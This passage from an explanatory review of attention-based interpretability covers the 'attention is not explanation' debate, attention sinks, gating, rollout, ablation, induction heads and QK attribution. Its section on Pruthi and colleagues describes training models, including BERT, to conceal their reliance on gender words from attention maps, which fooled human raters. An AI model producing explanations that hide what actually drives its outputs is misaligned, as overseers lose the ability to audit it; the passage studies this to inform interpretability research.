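Such adversaries exist. On IMDb, one had attention weights with an average JSD of 0.405 from the original model's, but its predictions differed by only 0.014 on average and its F1 score was 0.906. On SST, the weights could change a lot with almost no effect on predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that these results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they found that Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had made it look easier than it is.

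Wiegreffe and Pinter also put an adversary's weights into the simple network, which then usually did badly. On IMDb it scored 0.700, well below the 0.863 it reached with uniform weights, although the adversary itself was as accurate as the original model. On a fourth dataset, about types of anaemia, however, the adversary's weights worked as well as the original ones. They concluded that in ordinary training, attention learns something meaningful about the words, and that an adversary can't easily replace what it learns.

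That conclusion is reasonable, but it is about which words are useful for the task, and a model can reach its answer without using all of them. The test also scores the simple network against the correct labels. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using correct labels to evaluate faithfulness, since a faithful explanation should also account for a model's mistakes.

### Training a model to hide what it uses

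Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, asked whether someone could deliberately train a model to use certain words without showing it in the attention map. They chose tasks in which they knew that some words were necessary for high accuracy, and added a penalty for attending to those words:

R = −λ log(1 − m)

Here m is the total attention weight on the chosen words. The penalty is 0.69λ when m is 0.5, but only 0.01λ when m is 0.01. The model can therefore lower the penalty by moving its attention elsewhere, even if it still uses those words.

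One task was to decide whether a short biography described a man or a woman. Pruthi and colleagues had labelled the biographies entirely by their pronouns, and models trained without the pronouns reached at most 73% accuracy. An LSTM classifier trained normally gave the pronouns 97% of its attention and was always right. After training with a penalty for attending to the pronouns, it gave them less than a millionth of one per cent and was still always right.

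In a task closer to real use, models had to tell surgeons from other physicians. Pruthi and colleagues had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, so gender helped predict the occupation. The penalty cut the LSTM's attention to words that reveal gender from 50% to below 0.1%, while accuracy stayed at 96.4%. Without those words, accuracy would have been about 93%. Pruthi's team then showed three graduate students heat maps of the attention and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students said yes for 66% of predictions with the ordinary maps and for none with the manipulated maps.

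The students also rated, on a scale from 1 to 4, how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions. The manipulated maps scored 2.67, slightly below the 3.00 for ordinary maps. Maps from an adversary like Wiegreffe and Pinter's scored only 1.00, because they often put nearly all the weight on one uninformative word. Three students are too few to estimate how often people would be fooled, but the manipulated maps were fairly plausible even though they were clearly unfaithful.

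Pruthi and colleagues also found how some of the models did it. After training the LSTM, they set its attention to the pronouns to zero, and it still classified more than 99% of the biographies correctly, because the recurrent network had already copied the information to neighbouring words. A simpler model without a recurrent network couldn't copy the information, and its accuracy fell to about 50% when they removed its remaining attention to the pronouns. It had compensated for its tiny attention weights by making the pronouns' vectors much longer.

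Penalizing attention to the words sometimes made the models perform worse. In one task, the models judged the sentiment of a film review followed by an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia. The penalty applied to the whole review, and the LSTM's accuracy fell from 77% to about 61%. In English-to-German translation, the penalty applied to the aligned source words. Cutting their share of attention from 21% to 7% lowered the BLEU score only from 24.4 to 23.7, but cutting it to 1% lowered the score to 20.6.

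### Which arguments hold up

If moving the attention weight from "waste" to "was" leaves the prediction unchanged, readers of a heat map cannot conclude, as they often do, that the model classified the review as negative because it attended to "waste" rather than "was". Jain and Wallace are right about this, and Wiegreffe and Pinter support it with complete adversarial models.

The word "waste" may still have contributed to the prediction. If three sentences in a question mention sport, a classifier can still choose the right topic when any one of them is removed, even though all three contributed to its original choice. A map that highlights only one of the sentences is incomplete but might still be accurate about that sentence. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that one prediction may have several good explanations, and argued that the model should then highlight all of them.

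Whether it is legitimate to alter attention weights independently of the model depends on the experiment's purpose. Jain and Wallace's altered weights help to show whether the output depends on the weights the model computed. Moore and Armstrong's stimulation of the frontal eye fields was informative for the same reason. The altered weights don't show that the model could have produced a different heat map, because the model never computes them. Unnatural weights may also produce an average unlike anything the final layer received in training, in which case its response would be weak evidence of normal behaviour.

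An adversarially trained model avoids that problem, but Jacovi and Goldberg point out that using one to disprove faithfulness assumes that two models with the same predictions must reason in the same way. This assumption is doubtful, since two programs can multiply the same numbers by different methods. The adversary may attend differently because it works differently, in which case each attention map could be faithful to its own model. Jain and Wallace's search mostly relies instead on the assumption that one model reasons similarly whenever it makes similar decisions on similar inputs. That assumption could also be false if the model has several ways of reaching the same answer.

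Pruthi and colleagues have the strongest case because they didn't need either assumption. They knew from the design of their tasks that the models had to use the chosen words, and the maps gave those words almost no weight. However, training rewarded their models for giving those words little attention, which isn't true of ordinary models. The experiment shows that an attention map doesn't prove that a model ignores something, especially if the person presenting the map also controlled the training. It didn't measure how often the maps of ordinary models mislead.

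Jacovi and Goldberg proposed asking how faithful an explanation method is for a particular model, task or kind of input, instead of whether it ever fails. They argued that any explanation simplifies the model, so critics can always find inputs for which it fails, and a method that never fails will probably never exist. The 2019 results make more sense when judged task by task, since the attention weights mattered to the prediction for patients with diabetes but barely mattered for hockey and baseball.

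### From recurrent classifiers to transformers

Jain and Wallace limited their conclusions to a few kinds of attention, and Serrano and Smith warned that models with many attention heads or with self-attention might behave differently.

In a classifier that reads a single text, the query is often a learned vector that is the same for every text. In the earlier comparison with salience, this leaves only the part of the attention score that depends on the key. Bibal and colleagues describe a study by Shikhar Vashishth and his co-authors (2019), which found that attention in such classifiers works more like a gate on each word. Changing the weights did much more damage in self-attention and in tasks with two texts, such as translation, where the query varies and the model has to match it to keys.

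A transformer head also leaves less room for alternative attention weights than a two-class classifier does. The classifier's prediction is a single number, so for a text of 179 tokens, weights that preserve it and sum to one typically have 177 free dimensions. A transformer head outputs a vector, which had 64 entries in the original model. Keeping that vector exactly the same imposes 64 conditions instead of one, which typically leaves 114 free dimensions for the same text and usually none for a text of 65 tokens or fewer. These counts apply only to exact substitutes, since small changes in the vector may not matter to the final output.

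Other differences make a transformer's attention maps harder to interpret. In the 2019 classifiers, all the input to the final layer passed through one set of attention weights. A transformer has many heads and a residual stream, so removing one weight may have little effect on the output even if that head normally matters. Its layers also mix information between tokens, much as the LSTM did.

Pruthi and colleagues did test one transformer, BERT, which Google released in 2018. They blocked the pronouns from exchanging information with the other words. The classifier uses the vector of a special token, and they penalised the head that attended most from that token to the pronouns. That head's attention to the pronouns fell from 99.7% to less than 0.001%, while accuracy in identifying gender stayed at 99.9%. The warning about deliberate deception therefore extends to transformers, though the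 measurements on ordinary LSTM classifiers may not apply to them.

### How researchers use the dispute now

By 2022, the argument had produced dozens of papers. Bibal and colleagues found them hard to compare because the papers used different tasks, models and definitions. Few dealt with multiple attention heads. Some researchers asked why anyone should use attention as an explanation when other methods existed. Others tried to make it a better explanation. For example, training LSTMs to give different words more distinct vectors made the weights more faithful.

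Bibal and colleagues also saw promise in supervised attention, in which people mark the important words and training shifts the model's attention towards them. Users accept the resulting explanations more readily, and the models often become more accurate. But supervision mainly makes attention more plausible as an explanation. Pruthi and colleagues had already shown that training can change where a model attends without changing which words it relies on. Bibal and colleagues agree that faithfulness needs a separate test.

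*Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (2025) cites the dispute as a reason to shape attention during training. It claims that this leaves no gap between explanation and mechanism, because attention directly contributes to the prediction. But attention also contributed directly to the predictions of the 2019 classifiers, and their attention maps could still be misleading.

Many recent papers cite the dispute routinely. *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026) summarises the two sides in a sentence, then uses attention maps together with another method to study how a model uses its sources. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) sides with Wiegreffe and Pinter, but also removes the most attended sentences from a legal case to check whether the predictions change. This check resembles Serrano and Smith's test,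 except that it removes the sentences from the text itself.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why language models sometimes use a word after being told not to. At the point of decision, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average of 0.011 of the attention weight when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. Averages this similar cannot explain why the model obeyed in some cases and not others, though averaging over heads could hide a difference in a few of them. The paper calls attention weights a routing signal and warns against treating them as a direct measure of what information the model uses.

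*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the original dispute rested largely on classifiers, and extends the question to models that generate text, including GPT-2 and two versions of Llama 3.2. Its experiments shift 16 to 24% of the attention weight, confirm the shift, and test whether the model's behaviour changes in the predicted direction.

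## Why a large weight can mislead

In a transformer, a token can receive most of a head's attention weight and still have almost no effect on the head's output. Its value vector may be very short, or the head may be putting surplus weight on it. Even when the token affects the output, its position may by that layer hold information about other words. Attention maps also leave out the MLPs, which do much of the model's computation.

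### Weights and vector lengths

Each token contributes a vector to a head's output: its value, after the head's output matrix W_O has transformed it, multiplied by its attention weight. The weight gives no indication of how long the transformed vector is. Suppose a head attends to three tokens:

| Token | Weight | Vector length | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
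| Second | 0.15 | 2.0 | 0.30 |
| Third | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

The first token has more than five times the weight of the second but contributes only about a quarter as much.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring this product instead of the weight alone, and applied it to BERT with 992 Wikipedia passages. Other researchers had noticed that many BERT heads give a lot of weight to the separator, a special token that marks the end of a stretch of text, yet changing that weight hardly affected the model's predictions. Kobayashi's team found that the separator's vector tended to be shorter where its weight was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with only −0.06 for ordinary words.

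BERT also seems to reduce the influence of common words by shortening their vectors. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), but rarity had almost no relation to attention weight (0.06), so an attention map would not show this effect.

The same correction helped with word alignment, the original use of attention maps. In a German-to-English transformer, Kobayashi and colleagues matched each English word to the German word with the largest weight or the largest contribution, then compared the matches with alignments marked by people. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with contributions. For these results, they paired the German word with the English word the decoder had just produced. When they paired it with the word the decoder produced next, the best layer's error rates rose to 47.7% and 41.4%. A heat map that labels each row with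 the next word, as the 2014 alignment plots did, can therefore be off by one word in a transformer.

A contribution with a long vector isn't necessarily important, because two long vectors can cancel each other out and later layers may be very sensitive to a short one. Agreement with human alignments is also stronger evidence that an explanation is plausible than that it is faithful to the model's computation.

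### Mixed positions and attention rollout

The labels on an attention map become less accurate in later layers, because each position collects information from other words. Brunner, Liu and colleagues measured this in BERT (*On Identifiability in Transformers*, 2019) by estimating how sensitive the vector at each position was to each input word. After the first layer, a word accounted for a median of 30.6% of the vector at its own position. After the last of the 12 layers, the median was 10.7%, and at 30% of positions some other word contributed more.

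A late layer's map that connects "it" to "cup" is therefore connecting two mixtures. The labels still have some use, because a simple learned transformation of the last layer's vectors could identify which word of the text was originally at each position 93% of the time.

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tries to trace the mixtures back to the input words. It averages the attention weights over all the heads in a layer to get a matrix W, then mixes in the identity matrix I to represent the residual stream:

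A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

Multiplying these matrices from the first layer up to layer L gives the rollout:

A_L A_(L−1) … A_1

Suppose that in the first layer "because" gives 0.6 of its weight to "Anna" and 0.4 to itself, while "it" attends only to itself. In the second layer, "it" gives 0.8 to "because" and 0.2 to itself. The adjustment for the residual stream halves the weight on "Anna" to 0.3 and the weight on "because" to 0.4. Rollout then attributes 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 of the final vector for "it" to "Anna", although "it" never attended to "Anna" directly.

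Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. In the last layer, this measure of importance had a correlation of 0.29 with the raw attention weights and 0.71 with rollout. But for a larger model that classified the sentiment of film reviews, they used gradients to measure importance, and the correlations were only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

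Rollout, like raw attention weights, ignores vector length. It treats a weight of 0.80 as 80% of the information that arrives through attention, however short the vector is. It also assumes that the residual stream and attention contribute equally in every layer, and it leaves out the MLPs. Abnar and Zuidema acknowledge making many simplifying assumptions. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, a 2026 paper that develops the method further, says that its terms "information flow" and "influence" refer to the rollout calculation, not to how the model's vectors change.

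*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout also gives the same map whichever answer the user wants explained. If an image classifier scores "scratch" and "dent" about equally, rollout can't show which parts of the picture favoured each label.

Rollout has a further problem in models that write text. Early tokens are visible to every later one, so they accumulate credit as rollout multiplies the matrices. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to such a model and compared it with the paper's own method, which changes attention to parts of the input and measures the effect on the output. In a test of finding the part of a text relevant to a question, rollout's average precision was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's method. The comparison is a little unfair to rollout, which was designed for a different type of model.

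### Different weights with the same output

Even within a single head, the weights can contain detail that never reaches the rest of the model. Suppose three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Whether the largest weight is on the middle token or the outer two, later layers receive the same number.

A BERT head's value vectors have 64 entries, so by the count of free dimensions in the previous section, different attention weights can give the same output once a text reaches 66 tokens. Brunner and colleagues proved that such alternative weights generally exist. Their proof relies on the fact that softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, so the weights can always shift slightly. In a long enough text, some of these shifts leave the output unchanged.

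They then removed the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and called the rest effective attention. In BERT's middle layers, the separator's large average weight mostly disappeared. This agrees with what Kobayashi and his co-authors found by measuring vector lengths. But effective attention weights can be negative, and for texts of fewer than 64 tokens they are usually identical to ordinary attention weights, even if some value vectors are very short.

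Later papers disputed which alternative weights should count. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) accepts only weights that the head's own queries and keys could produce, which is a stricter condition than summing to one. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) instead changes how effective attention is calculated so that the result still sums to one.

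The stricter condition is reasonable for asking whether the model could have attended differently, but it matters less for someone reading a heat map. If two sets of weights give the same output, the difference between them can't have affected anything the model did next, whether or not the head could have produced both.

### Attention sinks

Models that write text often give a lot of weight to the first token, much as BERT does to the separator. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) named such tokens attention sinks. In Llama-2-7B, heads in all but the first two layers attended heavily to the first token, regardless of its meaning.

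An assistant that runs for days can't store the keys and values of every token, so the obvious solution is to keep only the most recent ones. "Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" tested this with Llama-2-13B on a book and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between.

| Tokens kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The 1,024 most recent | 5,158 |
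| The first four and the 1,020 most recent | 5.40 |
| Four line breaks in place of the first four, and the 1,020 most recent | 5.60 |

The model breaks down without the first few tokens, even though their content hardly matters. This happens because softmax makes the weights sum to 1. If the first token has a weight of 0.8 and the others share 0.2, removing it multiplies every other weight by five. If its value vector was close to zero, the head's output also becomes about five times as long, and later layers were probably never trained on such outputs.

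Xiao and colleagues argue that heads use the first token because their weight must go somewhere even when no key matches, and every later token can attend to the first. When they trained small models with a special token at the start of every text, keeping that one token was enough. They also trained a model with a constant of 1 in the softmax denominator, like the one in the normalization formula for neurons. This should in principle make sinks unnecessary, but the model still relied on its early tokens.

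A large weight on the first word has a function, but it usually does not indicate that the word's meaning was important.

### What sinks do

The most common explanation for attention sinks is that they let a head add almost nothing to its output. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's key and value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. The token still gets high scores because its key vector points in nearly the same direction as many queries, but its short value vector adds little to the output.

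Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks help keep tokens distinct. Every layer mixes information between tokens, and too much mixing over many layers could make their vectors hard to tell apart. A sink lets a head leave a token's vector mostly unchanged.

But some sinks do pass on information. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, distinguish null sinks, whose values are close to zero, from broadcast sinks, which add nearly the same vector to every position. In DINOv2-G, a large vision transformer, they found null sinks mainly in the early and middle layers, with values less than a fifth of the usual length, and broadcast sinks mainly in later layers, with values of the usual length.

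To check this, they set a null sink's value to zero, which made little difference to the model's final vectors. Giving the sink an ordinary value or blocking attention to it disrupted those vectors. Removing the contribution of a broadcast sink's value also changed them. Both kinds of sink appear as the same bright stripe on an attention map, so you can't tell from the map whether a head is idle or is sending information to the whole image.

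It is less clear how common broadcast sinks are in language models. *BOS Summary* (2026), which studies models that process both pictures and text, cites evidence that the first token can carry information about the whole input, and that this information can affect what the model writes.

### Gated attention

If heads use null sinks because they have no other way to stay silent, giving them another way should make the sinks disappear. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this by multiplying each head's output by a gate:

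Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW_θ)

Y is the output of the heads, X holds the current tokens' vectors, and W_θ is a learned matrix. σ produces numbers between 0 and 1, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. When a head's gate is close to zero, the head outputs almost nothing.

A sink can also scale down a head's output, as a gate does. If the sink has a weight of 0.9 and a value of zero, the output is 0.1 times the weighted average of the other tokens' values, the same as if a gate of 0.1 had scaled that average. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) therefore describes the weight on a sink as an implicit gate.

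Qiu and colleagues trained models with 15 billion parameters and several versions of the gate:

| Gate | Average gate value | Weight on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% |
| On head outputs, separate for each head | 0.116 | 4.8% |
| On head outputs, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% |
| On the values | 0.221 | 29.7% |
| On head outputs, the same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% |
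| On head outputs, never below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% |

The sink almost disappeared only when each head could close its own gate in response to the current token. Most of the weaker versions remove one part of that ability, so comparing them with the full version gives stronger evidence for the "do nothing" explanation than comparing models with and without gates would.

The best gate also improved the models' predictions slightly. Removing sinks made little difference on texts within the trained length of 32,000 tokens, where a smaller gated model scored 79.8 on a test of long-text skills and the ordinary one scored 79.5. When the researchers stretched both models to 128,000 tokens without further training, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. The researchers suggest that sinks adapt badly to the stretching, but say they have no rigorous explanation.

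*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) compares models during training and confirms that gating greatly weakens the first token's dominance. In the vision transformers that Fesser and colleagues studied, however, gating removed the null sinks but increased the number of broadcast sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) found no clear effect in small, briefly trained models. The average weight on the sink fell from 0.316 to 0.261 with gating, but it ranged from 0.089 to 0.455 among the ungated models alone. The gates had never learned to close, so these results are weak evidence of what gating does in large models.

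Gating removes the stripe from the attention map, but it also adds gate values that the map doesn't show. A head can give 0.9 of its weight to a word while its gate is close to zero, and the map will still show a bright square. In the best of the 15-billion-parameter models, the average gate value was only 0.116, so the gates greatly reduced most of what the heads computed.

### What happens outside the attention map

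A layer's MLP processes each position separately, so it never appears on an attention map. Yet it usually has more parameters than the layer's attention does. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the Llama design, in which the MLP has three matrices and a hidden layer three or four times as wide as the token vectors. If all the attention heads together are as wide as a token vector, the MLP holds roughly 70 to 75% of the layer's parameters.

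MLPs help create attention sinks. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in the second layer adds enormous numbers to a few entries of certain tokens' vectors. These numbers stay in the residual stream until an MLP near the end of the model cancels them. In the layers between, the model rescales each vector before using it, which makes the affected tokens' vectors almost the same whatever the text is. Heads can then learn to use these tokens as sinks. The most conspicuous feature of an attention map may therefore come partly from MLPs, which the map doesn't show.

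The sinks don't depend on the huge numbers, however. Sun and colleagues suppressed the numbers by changing how the model rescales its vectors, and the sinks remained. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, gating the values cut the largest numbers from about 1,050 to 125, but the first token still received 30% of the attention weight.

In 2022, Kevin Meng and his colleagues reported that GPT models store factual associations, such as the link between a landmark and its city, mainly in MLP layers. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". An attention map might show the last position taking information from "Tower". But if an MLP had already added the city at the "Tower" position, the map wouldn't show that step or what the attention head copied.

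Attention maps also leave out the information that the residual stream carries forward. Attention rollout gives that information a fixed share of one half, which is only a guess at how much it matters.

### Raising attention to function words

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Sagar Dangal and Manoj Shakya tested whether giving more weight to articles, prepositions and punctuation marks makes these tokens more useful. Some researchers believe they help models keep track of context.

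Some evidence suggested that these tokens matter. In OPT-1.3B, a model from Meta, replacing the prepositions before a word made the model less likely to predict it. At 16 of 21 distances, the effect was larger than that of replacing the same number of content words. In another experiment, with GPT-2, inserting commas at likely clause boundaries lowered the probability of a word 80 tokens away by 0.007, while inserting random content words lowered it by 0.029. Part of this difference may come from position, because the content words were inserted at random places.

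The main experiment raised the attention score of every function token by as much as 2, in every layer and head. An increase of 2 multiplies the exponential of a score by 7.4, but the attention weights rose much less because they must sum to 1 and many tokens received the same boost. At a distance of five tokens, the average weight on a function token rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B, from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and by 24% in Llama 3.2 1B.

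The extra weight mostly didn't help. Neither GPT-2 nor Llama 3.2 1B improved significantly. OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens but got slightly worse at longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. Llama 3.2 3B got worse by as much as 5 points. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens contribute through the information stored in their vectors rather than through the attention they receive.

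The evidence for this is limited. The largest model had 3.2 billion parameters, and each Llama result comes from only two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya checked only at a distance of five tokens that the weights had moved, while many of the disappointing results are for distances of 40 to 90. They also boosted every head equally, so damage in some heads could have hidden a benefit in a few others. It is also unclear what got better or worse. They report changes in "degradation", but their only formula for that term measures how attention weights fall with distance, not how the model behaves.

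A second experiment tested whether models whose attention falls off faster with distance are worse at retrieving facts. The models read four facts about invented people and had to favour the right name over the other three. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84% of trials and Llama 3.2 1B in 58.5%. Attention also fell off more slowly in OPT-1.3B, so this result is consistent with a link, although Dangal and Shakya present it as evidence against one. Their better evidence is that both models did better at longer distances, where attention was weaker, but the spacing between the facts also changed.

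### Discarding tokens by attention weight

Some methods save memory by using attention weights to decide which tokens' keys and values to keep in the cache. H2O and SnapKV, for example, keep tokens that have accumulated a lot of attention. Dangal and Shakya warn that these methods could discard tokens that still matter, because the attention a token receives may not reflect what it contributes. They didn't test this by removing tokens from a cache.

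The effect of removing one token from one head can be calculated exactly. If the token has weight α and value v, and the head's output is o, the output changes by

α(o − v) / (1 − α)

Removing a token with a very small weight therefore usually has little effect on that output, unless the token's value is unusually large. But a token with a large weight is often risky to remove, even if its own contribution is tiny. In the table at the start of this section, the first token contributes only 0.08, but removing it raises the weights of the other two from 0.15 and 0.05 to 0.75 and 0.25. A method that ranked tokens by contribution alone could discard tokens like this one and fail in the same way as the cache that kept only recent tokens. It could avoid this by discarding only the token's value and keeping its share of the softmax denominator.

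Past weights may not predict which tokens will matter for later queries. If a text contains "mango=wood" and nobody has yet asked about the mango, that pair may have received very little attention. Once its keys and values are deleted, the model can't look them up. Keeping the attention sinks and the latest tokens doesn't solve this. Xiao and colleagues kept models stable over four million tokens that way, but say it doesn't extend the models' memory.

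## Causal and feature-level accounts of attention heads

An attention map shows where a head attends. To explain the head, researchers also need to know whether it affects the model's output and why it attended to one position instead of another. They can test its effect by switching it off or changing what it computes. More recent methods trace its attention scores back to recognisable features of the text.

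### Ablation and activation patching

In an ablation, researchers replace a head's output with zeros, or with its average over many texts, and measure how the model's predictions change. Using zeros is cruder because the later layers were trained with the head's usual output, so removing it can disrupt them even on a text where the head contributes nothing useful.

Activation patching tests more specifically what information a part of the model carries. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, then copy that part's activity from one run into the other. For example, a good model completes "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice". If the second sentence starts with "Alice" instead, the answer is "Bob". Suppose that on the original prompt the model's score for "Alice" is 3 points higher than its score for "Bob", and that copying one head's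 output from the other run cuts the gap to 1 point. The prompts differ only in which name is repeated, so the head's output must carry information that depends on which name that is.

Kevin Wang and colleagues used patching in 2022 to find the heads behind this behaviour in GPT-2 small. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) describes the result as a circuit of 26 heads, out of the model's 144. Some detect that "Bob" appears twice, others suppress that name, and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. A name mover's attention map would show a large weight on "Alice", but not that the weight is there because other heads had ruled out "Bob".

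Patching is slow because each connection between heads needs its own test. Chen and colleagues instead work backwards from the answer through the heads and MLPs of a single run, dividing up the credit for the prediction. In GPT-2 small, the correct name received the most credit on 97% of prompts like this one. That could reflect the model copying the name, so they also checked whether it suppressed "Bob". The first "Bob" kept its credit and the second lost it, which did not happen in control prompts with three different names.

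### Induction heads

The best-known heads studied this way are induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Aunt Sally" appears in a story and "Aunt" appears again later, an induction head attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" and makes the model more likely to predict "Sally" as the next word.

Induction normally takes two attention heads in different layers. In a text that contains "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the earlier head attends from each token to the one before it, so the position of "Sally" stores the information that the previous token was "Aunt". The induction head's query at the second "Aunt" matches that information in the key for "Sally", and its OV circuit copies "Sally" to the output. The induction head's attention map shows the connection from "Aunt" to "Sally" but not the earlier head that made it possible.

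Elhage and colleagues described induction heads in small models in 2021. The following year, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic looked for them in 34 models, identifying candidates from their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where grammar and meaning can't help. They suspected that induction heads are responsible for much of in-context learning, which they measured as how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early ones. This ability improved abruptly during training, at about the time induction heads formed.

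Some other change in the model could have produced both the induction heads and the jump in in-context learning, so Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture to let each key include information about the previous token. This allows an induction head to form without a head in an earlier layer. The jump then came sooner in two-layer models and also appeared in one-layer models, which don't normally have it. Ablating induction heads in small trained models also reduced in-context learning. For large models, their evidence was mostly correlational.

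### When other heads compensate

Ablation can make an important head look unimportant. Suppose a head adds 2 points to the score of the right answer. If researchers remove it and a later head that had been adding nothing starts adding 1.5 points, the score falls by only 0.5.

Wang and colleagues found "backup" name mover heads in GPT-2 small. These heads did little until the researchers ablated the regular name movers, and then they took over copying the names. This required no further training, because the backup heads read from the residual stream and the ablation had changed its contents.

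One remedy is to freeze the rest of the model's attention at its original values while changing one head, which in the example would reveal the full 2 points. This measures what the head contributed to the model's answer, whereas ablation without freezing tests whether the model would still have given that answer without the head. A head can contribute a great deal even when ablating it has hardly any effect, so a small ablation effect is weak evidence that an attention map misrepresented what the model used.

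### QK attribution

Even a successful intervention on a head doesn't show why the head attended where it did. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called QK attribution. The method extends Anthropic's earlier attribution graphs, which map how features in a model influence each other and the output, but treat attention weights as fixed. For a prompt about Aunt Sally, the earlier graph showed that "Sally" features at the earlier "Sally" token led the model to say "Sally", but not why any head had attended to that token.

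The method starts with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to approximate each vector in the residual stream as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Researchers label the features by looking at the texts in which they are active. If the query position has features f_i with activations a_i, and the key position has features g_j with activations c_j, then

x_q = Σ_i a_i f_i + bias + error

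x_k = Σ_j c_j g_j + bias + error

Before scaling, the attention score is x_qᵀ W_QK x_k, where W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. Multiplying this out gives one term for every pair of features:

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i c_j (f_iᵀ W_QK g_j) + terms with a bias or an error

The terms add up exactly to the score, so researchers can list them by size and see which pairs of features produced it. One of the paper's prompts asks in what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Suppose a head attends from the end of this prompt to "1945", with the following invented numbers:

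| Query side | Key side | Product of activations | Interaction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About to answer a multiple-choice question | Correct answer | 2 × 2 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Bias | Correct answer | 1 × 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| About to answer a multiple-choice question | Year | 2 × 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Bias | Year | 1 × 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Most of the score of 4.6 comes from the match between needing an answer and finding one marked as correct. An attention map would show only the weight on "1945", which would look the same if the head simply attended to the middle option.

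The remaining step is to find which heads to examine. For each edge in the graph, Kamath and colleagues calculate a loading for every head that could have carried it:

loading = a_s a_t (v_tᵀ W_O W_V v_s) A

Here v_s and v_t are the directions of the source and target features, a_s and a_t are their activations, and A is the head's attention weight between the two positions. The loading therefore combines the attention weight with the OV circuit's effect on the source feature. A head that attends strongly but copies nothing relevant has a loading near zero.

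Features many layers apart could influence each other through a vast number of chains of heads. The researchers avoid tracing these chains by recording features at every layer, so that each edge passes through at most one layer of attention. The drawback is that influence through the MLPs is no longer linear, and an attribution may hold only for the prompt studied.

### Testing the explanations

QK attribution is a calculation, so its explanations still need testing. In the multiple-choice case, Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features that the relevant heads read at option B. In two further tests, they also added these features to A or to C. The model's answer changed with these interventions, which they take as confirmation of the mechanism.

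In this account, the model chooses B because it has marked "1945" as correct, but how it arrived at that mark is less clear. The graph suggests that features for "1945" and for the end of World War II together produced the mark, but error terms, the part of the activity that the features don't capture, hide the details.

Induction was clearer in the Aunt Sally prompt, where the heads that copied "Sally" attended partly to any name and partly to names of aunts or uncles. When Kamath's team removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from these heads' input at "Sally", leaving the OV circuit unchanged, the model predicted generic names for an aunt instead of completing the pattern. They had to change roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads, and they suspect this was because other heads compensated. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

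The same edge can also have opposite meanings depending on the head that carries it. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the edges that led to the answer came from similar features at the word "banana". But heads that the researchers call concordance heads carried them when the colour was right, and discordance heads carried them when it was wrong. An attention map averaged over heads would obscure this difference.

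To test this, the researchers steered the heads' input at the colour word in the yellow banana prompt from yellow towards red. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the model's answer changed to "No". The same heads also seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers had expected the model to work out the right answer and compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of that in either case.

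### Competition between positions

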